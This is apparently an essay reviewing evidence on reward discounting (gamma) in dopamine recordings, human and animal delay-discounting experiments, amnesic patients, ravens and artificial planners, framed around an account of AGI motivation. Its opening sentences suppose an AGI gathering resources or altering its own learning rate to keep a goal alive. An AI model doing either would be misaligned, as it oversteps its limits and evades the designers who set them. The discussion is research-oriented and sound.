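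An AGI with a low gamma could therefore begin a 15-year plan with enthusiasm and abandon it after a few days. Programmers would still have reason to worry if it used those days to gather resources, or to change its learning rate so that its interest never faded.

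## Recordings from dopamine neurons

How quickly a goal loses value with delay depends on gamma. Most researchers who try to measure gamma in the brain look at dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain cells release into the striatum, where Byrnes places the critic. According to the leading theory, short bursts and dips of dopamine carry the TD error. In trained animals, dopamine cells fire strongly for an unexpected reward and less for an expected one. They also fire at a cue that predicts reward and fall quiet when an expected reward doesn't come.

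### Reading a discount from a cue

Suppose a tone sounds without warning and a thirsty mouse gets water D seconds later. The critic's estimate is close to zero before the tone and R × gamma^D just after it, where R is the value of the water, so the TD error at the tone is about R × gamma^D. If dopamine carries that error, the burst should shrink as the delay grows, and the rate at which it shrinks gives gamma. For example, if the burst is 1 for immediate water, 0.9 for water one second away and 0.73 for water three seconds away, then gamma is 0.9 per second, or about 0.97 per 0.3-second step.

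Kobayashi and Schultz found this kind of shrinkage in monkeys, according to the review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*. The bursts shrank along a roughly hyperbolic curve, about as steeply as the same animal discounted delayed rewards in a separate choice task.

### A circuit with a discount built in

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, estimated gamma without varying any delays. They started from the TD error in continuous time:

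$$\text{TD}(t) = r(t) + \frac{dV}{dt} + \ln(\gamma)\,V(t)$$

The term ln(γ) is zero when γ is 1 and negative when γ is lower. If value holds steady and no reward comes, the TD error is therefore zero without discounting and negative with it. With discounting, value should rise as an expected reward gets closer, so the error stays slightly negative for as long as value stays flat.

The researchers made D1 neurons, a class of striatal cells, sensitive to light. They had already found that these cells behave somewhat like a critic. When an odour regularly came before artificial dopamine release, the cells' response to the odour grew, but the cells didn't respond to the dopamine itself. The researchers then drove the cells with seven patterns of light, including ramps and three-second trains of 5, 10 or 20 flashes a second.

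The D1 neurons followed the light closely, but dopamine rose when the light came on and dipped when it went off. During the three-second trains, dopamine settled below its normal level, and lower still when the flashes were faster. Campbell and colleagues estimated a gamma of 0.53 per second from 55 dopamine cells. Their model predicted new responses substantially worse when they fixed gamma at 1, and more complex models did no better than the TD equation.

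In the fitted model, D1 neurons first excite dopamine cells quickly, then inhibit them more slowly. If the two effects were equal, the circuit would simply subtract past value from present value. The inhibition is larger, and the imbalance sets the discount factor, gamma.

Flashes of light are a crude substitute for thoughts or rewards, but a test with six mice used real water. Silencing the same part of the striatum made dopamine cells respond much more to expected water, without increasing their response to unexpected water. This should happen if the region supplies the expectation, although the test didn't measure gamma.

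Two other groups recorded from mice that had learned cues for different delays. Masset and colleagues (2025) estimated a gamma of 0.56 per second. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa and colleagues (2025) estimated about 0.9 from 43 identified dopamine cells in six mice, using delays of up to six seconds.

| Study | Gamma per second | Time until a reward keeps 37% of its weight | Weight after 10 seconds | Weight after a minute |
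|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | 0.53 | 1.6 seconds | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| Masset and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.7 seconds | 0.3% | practically 0 |
| Sousa and colleagues | about 0.9 | 9.5 seconds | 35% | 0.2% |

### Many discount factors at once

A single figure for each study hides wide variation between cells. Masset and colleagues found that some dopamine cells respond mainly to immediate outcomes while others track rewards over much longer periods, according to Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology. Researchers had previously attributed this variation to noise.

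This spread in gamma could be useful to the brain. A cell with a gamma of 0.5 per second gives the same response, 0.25, to a reward of 1 in two seconds and a reward of 2 in three seconds. A cell with a gamma of 0.9 gives 0.81 to the first and 1.46 to the second, so the brain could work out both the size of the reward and its delay from the two cells together. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where Sousa's group works, describes the population as encoding a map of possible outcomes across time and magnitude. A brain with such a map could apply any time preference to those outcomes, including none. However, the map would not cover delays so long that even the cells with the highest gamma no longer responded.

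Gamma may also depend on what the animal is used to. When Sousa and colleagues removed the longest delay from their task, the cells' discount factors tended to fall (p = 0.04 in a one-tailed test). Removing the shortest delay had no clear effect. This evidence is weak, but it fits Sousa (2024), a doctoral thesis describing a neural code that adapts to the statistics of the environment. Campbell and colleagues, however, cite Masset's group for the view that a cell keeps its gamma from one task to another. If gamma adapts, we can't use a value measured in a six-second task to predict gamma in an animal used to waiting for hours.

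Discounting also varies between regions of the striatum. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained five rats on tones that predicted a sugar pellet after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. In the ventral striatum, the dopamine burst for a pellet 0.6 seconds away was only slightly smaller than the burst for an immediate one. In the dorsolateral striatum, which contributes to quick movements, it was much smaller. Discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral region and slowest in the ventral region, with both exponential and hyperbolic fits.

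In another experiment by Mohebi and colleagues, ventral dopamine was slow to respond differently to a tone that usually led to a pellet and one that never did. They attribute this to a horizon that spans many trials, because an animal that looks that far ahead can expect pellets whichever tone it hears. They reproduced the pattern in a simulated network whose three parts had time constants (the delay at which a reward keeps 37% of its weight) of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. They chose these values for the simulation, so the 1,000 seconds is not a measurement.

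They also suggest why the regions might differ. If the brain applies a fixed discount at each change of state, a region whose state changes often will discount faster per second. On that view, a state that lasted for months, such as "I'm training to be a doctor", would add only one discount. Standard TD methods for long actions don't work this way, but the brain may not follow them.

The studies differ on which region's signals reflect the most distant rewards. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* (Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) reports a pattern in monkeys like the one in Mohebi's rats. One dopamine cell in the ventromedial midbrain fitted a gamma of 0.66, and one in the dorsolateral midbrain fitted a gamma of 0. Gamma here applies to successive rewards in a series of trials, not to seconds. But in Campbell and colleagues' mice, gamma was if anything closer to 1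 in the dorsal striatum than in the ventral striatum, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Why a mixture looks hyperbolic

A population of exponential discounters can produce a curve that isn't exponential. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated an agent made up of many small ones, each with its own gamma, which voted on what to do. With discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight of a reward d steps away is

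$$\int_0^1 \gamma^d \, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

This is hyperbolic discounting with κ = 1. A reward nine steps away keeps 10% of its weight, compared with 0.2% for a single discounter with a gamma of 0.5. The curve flattens because the members with a low gamma soon contribute almost nothing, leaving nearly all the remaining weight to those with a high gamma. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish adjusted the delays of two rewards of different sizes until their simulated agent chose them equally often, the delays were related as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

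The average of a finite number of exponential discounters stops matching the hyperbola at long delays. Ten discounters with gammas of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 give a reward 100 steps away an average weight of 0.06%, while the hyperbola gives it 1%. A brain that mixes discount factors could therefore look patient over a range of delays but still have a limit on how far ahead it cares, which its highest gamma would set.

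A single gamma can also produce a hyperbolic curve if the same concept stays active throughout the wait, so the curve doesn't prove a mixture of gammas. The monkeys' dopamine responses are compatible with either explanation.

### Byrnes's claim and the circuit study

The circuit study is direct evidence against Byrnes's comment, in his discussion of the candy store, that biology contains no exponentially discounted sums of future rewards. Campbell and colleagues fitted a dopamine response that, without reward, is zero only if value grows by a factor of 1/0.53, or about 1.9, each second. An exponentially discounted value also grows by a constant factor each second as a reward approaches. Dopamine strengthens the D1 neurons' response to an earlier odour too, so repeated learning should push these neurons' activity towards such values.

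The evidence for the "sum" is weaker. The mice got no rewards during the light patterns, so those experiments tested only how the circuit compares one value estimate with the next. Byrnes's switch critic makes the same comparison between overrides, without a discount. If it had a gamma of 0.53 per second, it would produce the same bursts and dips. The two designs differ only when a reward arrives and more are on the way. The monkey recordings favour summation in that case, because dopamine cells responded to several future rewards, not only the next one.

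Byrnes could give up the claim about discounting without weakening his argument much, as he already allows that the brain probably has some adjustable parameter of this sort. He could also use the measurement to support his argument. People board buses to get lunch ten minutes away, but at a gamma of 0.53 per second, that lunch would keep less than one part in 10^160 of its value. If human dopamine circuits resemble those of mice, something other than this discounted value must motivate the trip. One candidate is a concept that stays active from the plan to the meal.

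But the same low gamma makes it harder to keep a goal's value during a long wait. A steadily active concept would produce a steady dip in dopamine, which would keep lowering the concept's value. With a learning rate of 0.001 per 0.3-second step, the value would fall to 37% of its starting level after about 29 minutes of active thought, compared with 8 hours at a gamma of 0.99 per step. Byrnes's account would then depend even more on rewards along the way or pauses in learning.

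### Dopamine that climbs towards a goal

In some tasks, dopamine rises during the pursuit of a goal instead of dipping. In *Tamping Ramping*, Lloyd and Dayan (2015) discuss an experiment in which Howe and colleagues measured dopamine in rats running through mazes for a reward. Dopamine climbed gradually from the start of the run to the goal and peaked higher for larger rewards. When a rat paused on the way, dopamine closely followed the rat's distance from the goal.

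The dopamine signal peaked at about the same level in longer mazes and on slower runs, so it rose more gradually when the journey was longer. A fixed discount factor per second fits this poorly, because it would give a distant goal a lower value at the start and put most of the rise in the last few seconds, however long the path. A signal that stretches to fit the path looks more like a measure of progress, which could in principle cover a journey of any length.

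The ramp is also a puzzle for TD learning in general. A rat that has run the maze many times can predict the rise, and a predictable error should disappear with practice. The error can persist only if value keeps rising faster than discounting alone requires. If the estimates at four successive points are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and gamma is 0.9, the TD errors between them ramp up from 0.8 to 1.6 to 3.2. But learning should raise the early estimates until those errors vanish, so something must keep the early estimates low.

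TD theorists have proposed several things that might do so. One is that the animal is unsure where it is and keeps correcting its estimate from what it sees on the way. Another is that, between runs, it forgets part of what it has learned.

Lloyd and Dayan have another explanation for shorter ramps before an action. In their account, the critic can't predict exactly when the actor will act, so the start of an action produces a positive prediction error. In an experiment by Roitman and colleagues, rats that took more than five seconds to press a lever for sugar had a dopamine peak of 110 nanomolar at the press, about twice the 54 nanomolar at the cue. For the long ramps in mazes, Lloyd and Dayan propose a slower signal, similar to an average rate of reward, that controls how vigorously the animal moves. Their model of that signal still discounts future rewards, so ramps alone don't show that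 the brain lacks a discount factor.

### Does dopamine carry a TD error at all?

Jeong and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative, ANCCR, in 2022. In their theory, the brain learns by looking back from a reward for its likely causes, and dopamine marks events that matter for this search. The relevant timescale is how long the memory of past events lasts. The environment sets it, because the memory should last longer where events are rarer.

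Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction of this theory in mice in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*. Each trial had an eight-second tone, followed a second later by sugar water. Dopamine ramped up during the tone only if the pitch changed as the reward approached and the gaps between trials were short, averaging 8 seconds rather than 55. The ramps appeared on the first day of short gaps, and a longer gap before a trial tended to mean a weaker ramp on that trial. A second group of mice, trained in a different order, gave the same result. So did mice running down a virtual corridor, although their ramps took longer to change.

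A gamma that operates only within each trial doesn't explain why the gap before the trial should matter. TD theorists could explain this by adding an assumption that the animal's memory lapses or uncertainty depend on the gap. ANCCR also has trouble explaining reports that ramps in mazes weaken with practice. Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that these reports don't fit a simple effect of the gap, and suggest that an animal's memory may lengthen as its environment proves stable.

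The circuit study is the strongest defence of TD learning. An earlier experiment had not found TD-like responses after pairing a cue with artificial dopamine release, but Campbell and colleagues found them in five mice. Dopamine came to rise at the odour and dip when the expected stimulation didn't come. The effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. The researchers also accept that natural behaviour involves other circuits, so the striatum could compute TD errors while much of an animal's learning follows other rules.

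If ANCCR is right, the brain has no fixed discount factor for an AGI's designers to copy. In an AGI that learned this way, rare rewards would lengthen the memory that links causes to outcomes, and its programmers could not shorten its foresight just by lowering a discount factor.

### From seconds to years

Fifteen years is about 40 million times the 12-second delay in the experiment by Mohebi and colleagues. Even with the 1,000-second time constant in their simulation, a reward one day away would keep less than one part in 10^37 of its weight. Either the brain has cells with far longer horizons, or people's long-term plans don't depend on this circuit discounting rewards exponentially with each second of delay.

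Long horizons are hard to detect with short tasks. With a time constant of 1,000 seconds, a cue for a reward 12 seconds away should produce a burst 98.8% as large as an immediate reward does, compared with 100% without discounting. Noise in the recordings easily hides that difference. Sousa and colleagues had a version of this problem when five of their cells fitted discount factors above 1, as if delay made a reward more valuable. Three of the five had no recordings with an immediate reward for comparison, and after the researchers filled in a substitute, the estimates no longer differed significantly from 1. Cells like these might have a horizon of a minute or a year.

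The animals also had extensive practice with the same few cues, so the recordings can't show how a brain values an outcome it has never experienced. The predictors in these experiments were odours, tones and places, so the recordings also can't show what happens when a person holds an abstract goal in mind.

In many of these tasks, the animal also received the water or sugar regardless of what it did. A discount in its dopamine response is therefore a property of a learning signal. Researchers can only measure an animal's effective horizon by giving it a choice.

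## Experiments on how people and animals value delayed outcomes

In a delay-discounting task, an experimenter offers a small reward soon or a larger one later, and varies the amounts until the two seem equally good. Someone who is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in a year values the delayed $100 at half its face amount. Repeating the procedure at other delays gives a curve, and for people and animals alike the curve usually fits the hyperbolic formula better than a fixed gamma:

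$$V = \frac{R}{1 + kD}$$

R is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and k measures how steeply value falls. A reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k. With k at 0.02 per day, $100 is worth $50 after 50 days and $12 after a year. A fixed gamma that also gave $50 at 50 days would make it worth about 60 cents after a year.

A mixture of discount factors can produce a hyperbolic curve, and so can a single concept that stays active throughout the wait, so the curve's shape doesn't reveal its cause. A more informative experiment keeps the rewards and delays the same and changes something else, such as what the person is thinking about. This shouldn't affect the person's choices if a fixed gamma sets the value of a delayed reward, but it should if the person is judging an imagined plan.

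### Seconds and days

In *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave 63 students in Shanghai three tasks. In every trial, a student could take 4 coins immediately or a different number later. In one task the delays lasted seconds, and a student who chose to wait had to watch a clock on the screen until the coins appeared. In another the delays lasted days, and the researchers paid out one randomly selected choice on the promised date. The third task also used delays of seconds but described the offers with sounds instead of words.

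Students who were impatient over seconds tended to be impatient over days too. The correlation was 0.61 between the two tasks with written offers and 0.40 between the sound task and the task in days. This suggests that the same trait influences both kinds of choice. However, *Experience Matters*, which compared hypothetical delays with real ones, reports no correlation between its new choice tasks and a standard questionnaire about delays of weeks and months.

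The rates themselves differed greatly. For the average student, k was about 0.03 per second in one task and 0.02 per day in the other, so a reward lost half its value in 33 seconds in the first task and in 52 days in the second. At the first task's rate, a reward 52 days away would have kept less than a thousandth of one percent of its value. Coins were worth more money in the task with days, and people tend to discount large sums less steeply, but Lukinova and colleagues still found a gap of four orders of magnitude after allowing for this.

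One possible explanation is that the students looked at the number and ignored the unit, treating "10 seconds" and "10 days" as much the same. The researchers tested this by giving offers in days and in weeks to 16 people, who treated seven days roughly like one week and so weren't ignoring units. But converting weeks to days is easier than converting days to seconds, so the test doesn't fully rule out the explanation for the original tasks.

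Two other explanations remain. People may judge a delay by comparing it with the other delays on offer. In support of this, students were more willing to wait in their first few trials with seconds than in later ones, as if they were still used to thinking in days. Alternatively, watching a clock for 30 seconds may be unpleasant in a way that a 30-day delay isn't, because people can get on with their lives during the longer delay.

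No single gamma per second could produce both sets of choices. The second explanation fits easily with Byrnes's account, because a thought that includes half a minute of boredom should have a lower valence. The first is equally compatible with a discount factor that adapts to the range of delays on offer, as the dopamine recordings by Sousa and colleagues tentatively suggest. Under either explanation, a person's k measured in one setting poorly predicts how far ahead they care in another.

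### Picturing the future

Psychologists use the term "episodic future thinking" for imagining a specific event in one's own future, such as a birthday party. In a typical experiment, participants list events they expect at various times in the future. They then choose between money now and money later, while the screen shows the name of an event they expect around the date of the later payment. Other participants make the same choices without the reminder, or after imagining something else.

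On average, imagining the future makes people more patient. *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, by Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, combined 174 results from 48 articles on choices about money or health and estimated an effect of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). A more recent meta-analysis, *The Effect of Episodic Future Thinking on Intertemporal Monetary Choice*, by Cheng, Bi and Wu (2023), covers only choices about money. It includes 46 papers and 8,397 participants and estimates an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. With an effect that size, the average person who imagined the future would be more patient than about 69% of those who didn't.

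The effect could arise because participants guess the aim of the experiment. Someone who sees "your sister's wedding" next to an offer of money in six months may conclude that the researchers want them to wait, and so choose to wait. Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants in each experiment could have worked out its purpose, and concluded that guessing probably doesn't explain the effect, though these ratings are only judgements about what participants might have thought. The effect was larger when people imagined events more vividly, which is reassuring, although participants who want to please may also exaggerate how vivid their images are. Rösch and colleagues also included unpublished experiments, which made up 16% of the results, to reduce the bias towards positive findings.

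If the effect is real, it counts against the idea that a fixed gamma alone determines these choices, because the amount and the delay are the same with and without the reminder. But it doesn't show that imagining removes a discount. Suppose $100 in a year is normally worth $40 to someone now, and the thought of a party around that time adds $10 of appeal. The person will accept the later payment more often even though their discount factor hasn't changed. Both meta-analyses found that the effect depended on whether the imagined event was positive or negative, which fits this explanation.

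The imagined event may not need to be in the future. *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* reports that thinking about alternatives to the present can make people more patient. Part of the benefit may come from drawing attention away from the immediate reward. But Rösch and colleagues found evidence that thinking about the future specifically also contributes.

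In *Time in mind*, Kinley (2023) tested the most natural explanation of the effect, which is that people experience a later reward in advance and so appreciate its full value. He modeled this idea mathematically and ran several experiments, but the model's main predictions failed. He proposes an alternative that distinguishes concrete rewards from abstract ones. Imagining a meal may simulate the pleasure of eating it, while imagining a graduation ceremony may only bring up the idea of being a graduate, and how much this motivates someone depends on what they already think of graduates. This alternative is close to Byrnes's account of the student who wants to be a doctor, because in both cases the value belongs to a concept.

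The effect is moderate, and people who imagine the future still discount it. Cheng and colleagues also note that they looked only at choices made right after imagining. Their results therefore don't show whether a few minutes of imagining would keep someone saving for a year.

### Patients who can't imagine their own future

If patience came from imagining future events, people who can't imagine them should choose almost any immediate reward over any later one. K.C., a Canadian man with severe brain damage from a motorcycle accident, couldn't recall any event from his life. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would be doing the next day, he didn't know, and he described his state of mind as blank.

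In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012) gave K.C. a delay-discounting task. His choices were as consistent as those of healthy people, and his discount rate was within their range. He could not imagine how he would use the money or explain why he sometimes chose the larger, later amount.

Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, extended the work to six people with amnesia, including K.C., and 20 healthy controls. Participants chose between smaller immediate sums and a later $100 or $2,000, all hypothetical, at delays from one week to ten years. For each delay, a computer adjusted the immediate sum over six choices to find the amount the person considered equal to the later one. All six patients discounted the future smoothly, and all their scores were within 0.85 standard deviations of the control average.

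Afterwards, Kwan asked the patients how they had decided. One, who had a professional background in the subject, said he had estimated inflation and interest. Most of the others spoke of a "gut feeling". K.C. said he supposed he would put the money in the bank. None reported imagining an occasion for spending it.

This experiment had only six patients and 20 controls, so the margin of error on the average difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, nearly twice the effect that imagining the future has in healthy people. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate loss of patience, though it could hardly have missed a complete inability to value the future. The patients' average was very close to that of the controls. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, report that patients with this kind of damage have discounted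 normally in every such study, including their own, though the methods of analysis were fairly limited.

Researchers disagree about whether reminders of future events make these patients more willing to wait. In *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues found that reminders could still shift the choices of people with amnesia. The effect in most of the six patients was within the normal range, but in K.C. it was weaker than in about 95% of healthy people. Palombo and colleagues found no effect in their patients.

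The two groups used different reminders. Kwan's patients thought about real plans, such as a granddaughter's birthday party, which they could understand as facts without picturing the scene. Palombo's patients had to imagine a made-up event, such as spending $54 at a bar in a month. Their descriptions contained very little detail, and in healthy people the amount of perceptual detail predicted how much the reminder helped.

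The amnesia results are evidence against the claim that patience depends on vividly imagining the reward. Byrnes claims only that the critic responds to active concepts, and K.C. still had the concepts of money, a bank and a year. The thought "$2,000 next year" could therefore have positive valence even if he pictured no scene. The patients' choices fit this account, but they also fit a brain that discounts the stated amount for the stated delay.

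The task also didn't require patients to come up with a plan, since the experimenter supplied both options and they only had to evaluate them. Someone may value $2,000 next year as much as anyone else and still never think of doing anything today to earn it. In Byrnes's terms, the amnesia studies tested the critic, not the cortex's ability to generate plans, so a normal result is weak evidence about how far ahead such a patient would act in daily life.

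Rats with damage to the hippocampus, the brain region most closely associated with this kind of amnesia, do become more impatient. Palombo and colleagues suggest this is because rats have to learn about rewards and delays from experience, whereas people only have to read about them. If so, choosing between written offers may require less imagination than most decisions about the future.

### Patient agents that seem impatient

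Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, explain how an agent that cares equally about all times can behave as if it discounts. They compare the agent to a driver who sees a pothole ahead, thinks it is small and realises too late that it is large. The driver cared about hitting the pothole but saw it poorly from a distance.

In their model, the agent doesn't know how good a future event will be, so it simulates the event and gets a noisy impression. Let u be the event's true value and s the impression. Then

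$$s = u + \varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise that averages zero. Suppose also that events of this kind have an average value of zero and a variance of $\sigma_u^2$, and that the noise has a variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$ for an event t years away. The noise variance therefore doubles when the delay doubles.

A sensible agent doesn't take the impression at face value, because an unusually good impression is partly luck. If both the values and the noise follow bell curves, the best estimate multiplies the impression by the share of its variance that comes from real differences in value:

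$$E[u \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 t}\, s = \frac{s}{1 + \alpha t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}$$

The noise cancels out over many simulations, so the average estimate of an event worth u is u/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k. The agent does not prefer earlier rewards, and α depends only on how noisy the simulation is compared with how much events really differ.

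An agent that simulates more accurately therefore looks more patient. The agent treats a reward as worth half its true value at a delay of 1/α, and halving the typical size of the noise makes that delay four times as long. The table starts from an α of 0.1 per year.

| Typical size of the noise | α per year | Weight at 1 year | Weight at 10 years | Weight at 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
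| One half | 0.025 | 98% | 80% | 29% |
| One tenth | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

With a fixed gamma of 0.9 per year, a reward 100 years away would keep 0.003% of its weight however accurate the simulation became. Designers may choose a low gamma to guard against errors in a world model. Here, the agent's caution results from its uncertainty, not from a designer's choice, so it disappears when the uncertainty does.

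The formula looks like ordinary discounting because the average value is zero, but the effective horizon can be short even when the average isn't zero. Suppose events of this kind are worth 5 on average, and the agent compares two distant plans whose true values are 10 and 2. If the weight at that delay is 10%, its average estimates are 5.5 and 4.7. The agent still values the distant future, since it expects about 5 from either plan. But the difference between the plans has shrunk from 8 to 0.8, so an immediate advantage of 1 would be enough to make it choose the worse one.

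Gabaix and Laibson support their model with Blanchard and Hayden's experiment on monkeys. In an abstract choice task on a computer, the monkeys behaved as if delayed rewards lost 10% of their value every second, which would leave about 0.2% after a minute. When the same monkeys did a foraging task with similar timing, they hardly discounted at all. Blanchard and Hayden concluded that the monkeys had trouble understanding the abstract task. A fixed discount factor can't explain such a large difference in the same animals.

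The model also predicts that people should discount less when they know a subject well or have more time to think. In one study that Gabaix and Laibson cite, older workers who learned about the benefits of delaying their US state pension were four percentage points less likely to retire early. Good information could help people with any discount factor, though, so this result doesn't distinguish the model from competing models.

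Changes of mind provide a sharper test. Suppose α is 0.1 per day, and the agent can have a reward of 10 on day 30 or 15 on day 40. On day 0 it values them at 2.5 and 3 on average, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. On day 30 it sees the first reward clearly and values it at 10, while the second is still ten days away and seems worth only 7.5, so it takes the first. Someone who knew they were prone to temptation might pay on day 0 to remove the earlier option, but the agent in this model wouldn't, because it expects its estimates to be better informed by day 30.

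*It will be worth it, in the end* (Newall and Peacey, 2026) describes early experiments by the psychologist George Ainslie in which some animals learned to commit themselves to a larger, later reward by giving up their other options. Noisy foresight alone doesn't explain this behavior. Gabaix and Laibson accept that ordinary discounting and self-control problems may exist alongside the effect they describe, so we can't conclude from their model that people are perfectly patient underneath.

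The amnesia results are also hard to explain with the model. These patients can barely simulate future events, yet they don't discount very steeply, at least when choosing between sums of money. They should if patience depended on how well people simulate the future. Gabaix and Laibson could reply that people estimate the value of money from general knowledge, which these patients still have. The noise that causes discounting would then be in that knowledge, not in the imagined scene.

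### A horizon in the simulation itself

Newall and Peacey propose a simpler limit. In their model, people simulate the future forwards from the present and stop when they run out of attention. They discount everything up to that point at a constant rate and ignore everything after it. Suppose an essay takes a student 5 units of effort today and brings 20 units of reward in 30 days. A student who thinks ten days ahead sees only the effort and puts the work off. If the same student thought 30 days ahead, they would also see the reward and would start writing unless their discount rate was very high.

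Raising gamma to 1 wouldn't help this student, just as it wouldn't help a chess program whose search is too shallow. The student needs to think further ahead, and Newall and Peacey argue that the successful experiments on making people more patient all work by getting them to do this. Their paper is theoretical, however, and they leave direct tests of the model to others.

Their main assumption, that people simulate forwards from now, conflicts with Byrnes's account. If they were right, imagining each extra month would take more attention. In Byrnes's account, people can think of next summer's holiday without first imagining the spring. The experiments on imagining the future support Byrnes here, because participants seem able to think of a birthday party a year away as soon as they see its name on the screen. But when nobody supplies the event, people may well have to search for it step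 by step.

### The same curve without any delay

In *Complexity and Time* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea removed the wait. They asked people to value sums of money that shrank by a fixed percentage a given number of times but were payable immediately. For example, $100 that shrinks by 4% twelve times is worth about $61. Correct valuations of these payments would follow the same curve as discounting with a fixed gamma.

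People's answers instead showed the same anomalies as their choices about real delays. They behaved as if the first few rounds of shrinking took away far more than they really did and later rounds took away less, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Since everyone received the money on the same day, impatience couldn't be the cause. People who made larger errors in this task also showed stronger anomalies in their choices about delayed payments.

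Enke and colleagues attribute the pattern to complexity. Compound discounting is hard to do in one's head, so people fall back on answers that vary too little with the number of steps. This undermines a common argument that hyperbolic curves are evidence of a special weakness for the present. It doesn't show that people lack a discount factor, because the experimenters gave them the percentage to apply. A person with a constant gamma could make the same mistakes when applying it to a real delay.

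This makes it hard to infer an effective horizon from a discount curve. The curve reflects both how much people care about later outcomes and how well they can work out what those outcomes are worth, and choices between amounts and dates don't separate the two.

### Houses a century from now

Laboratory tasks rarely involve delays of more than ten years, but some market prices reflect how people value outcomes much further away. In Britain and Singapore, people can buy a home outright or buy a lease for a fixed period, often 99 or 999 years. When the lease ends, the home goes back to the landowner. The difference in price between a 100-year lease and outright ownership therefore shows what buyers will pay today for the use of the home from year 100 onwards.

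Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel (2015), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared the prices of similar homes in the UK and Singapore. A 100-year lease cost at least 10% less than outright ownership. If buyers had discounted future rents at a constant 6% a year, net of rent growth, the difference would have been about 0.3%. They estimated a discount rate below 2.6% a year for benefits a century away, which corresponds to a gamma above about 0.975 per year.

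The students in Shanghai discounted far more steeply. Their average curve for delays measured in days, if extended to 100 years, would leave a reward with 0.14% of its value. The comparison is rough because these are different people making different decisions, but it's another sign that no single rate covers everything a person might value.

Most buyers will be dead in 100 years, and probably few of them have imagined the home that far ahead. They may care about the resale price instead. Someone who plans to sell in ten years wants a home that the next buyer will value, and the next buyer cares about resale too. Value from far ahead reaches the present through a series of short steps, as in TD learning. House prices can therefore reflect events a century away even if no owner thinks beyond their own sale. The discount still compounds at each step, so the whole series of buyers has to discount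 slowly for any noticeable value to reach the present.

### Ravens, tools and learned value

Researchers can't ask animals about the future, so they look for signs that animals prepare for it. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) taught five ravens to use a stone to open a box that contained food. Later, with the box out of sight, the birds could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and several useless items. The box came back 15 minutes later, or 17 hours later in another version.

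The ravens usually picked the stone and used it when the box returned. They did similarly well with a token they could later trade to a person for food. They often passed up a small piece of food to take the useful object. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens, like great apes, can plan for events outside their current surroundings.

Johan Lind (2018) showed in *What can associative learning do for planning?* that a much simpler process can produce the same behaviour. His simulation essentially uses TD learning with a discount factor of 1. During training, the stone gains value because it leads to the open box and the food, while the other objects gain none. When the simulated raven later sees the tray, it takes the object with the highest value, without needing to represent the box, the next morning or the meal.

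Lind's model reproduced the main patterns in the raven experiment and in an earlier one with great apes. He claimed only that these experiments can't rule out associative learning, not that the animals can't plan. His learning rule moves from one event to the next, so a night when nothing relevant happens need not reduce the stone's value. The 17-hour delay is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a reinforcement-learning critic could have attached value to the stone during training, when the food was only moments away.

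People's foresight might sometimes work the same way, as in Byrnes's example of walking to a shelf for candy out of habit. Someone might also save every month only because saving has long felt like a good thing to do.

To tell planning from learned value, an experimenter would have to change the future outcome without changing the animal's history with the object. For example, ravens could first learn, without any stones present, that a blue light in the evening means the box won't return the next day. On an evening with the blue light, a raven planning for the morning should leave the stone and take the food. A raven that relied only on the stone's learned value would keep picking the stone until enough unrewarded choices had lowered that value.

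## Experiments on artificial agents

Artificial agents allow a more direct test than ravens do, because their designers choose the discount factor, gamma, and usually publish it. If gamma alone set how far ahead an agent cares, an agent with a discount horizon of 17 seconds would never work towards a reward 20 minutes away. At least two agents have collected such rewards. Whether this shows that something besides gamma matters depends on where the agents' foresight came from, which is easier to trace in a program than in an animal.

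### Planners with a low gamma

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, gave planners a correct world model and ran them at four values of gamma. In one problem, the planner has to pick the best of four options. It can make an inspection that is right 80% of the time, with a penalty of 0.5, and it receives a reward of 10 for the best option and 1 for any other. In another, it has to diagnose which of four conditions is present. Each test subtracts 1 from the reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 50.

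One planner cared only about reward, and the other also placed value on information. The table gives the results for the information-seeking planner.

| Gamma | Inspections before choosing | Best option chosen | Tests before diagnosis | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 59% | 5.8 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 2.1 | 60% | 6.1 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 86% | 9.9 | 97% |
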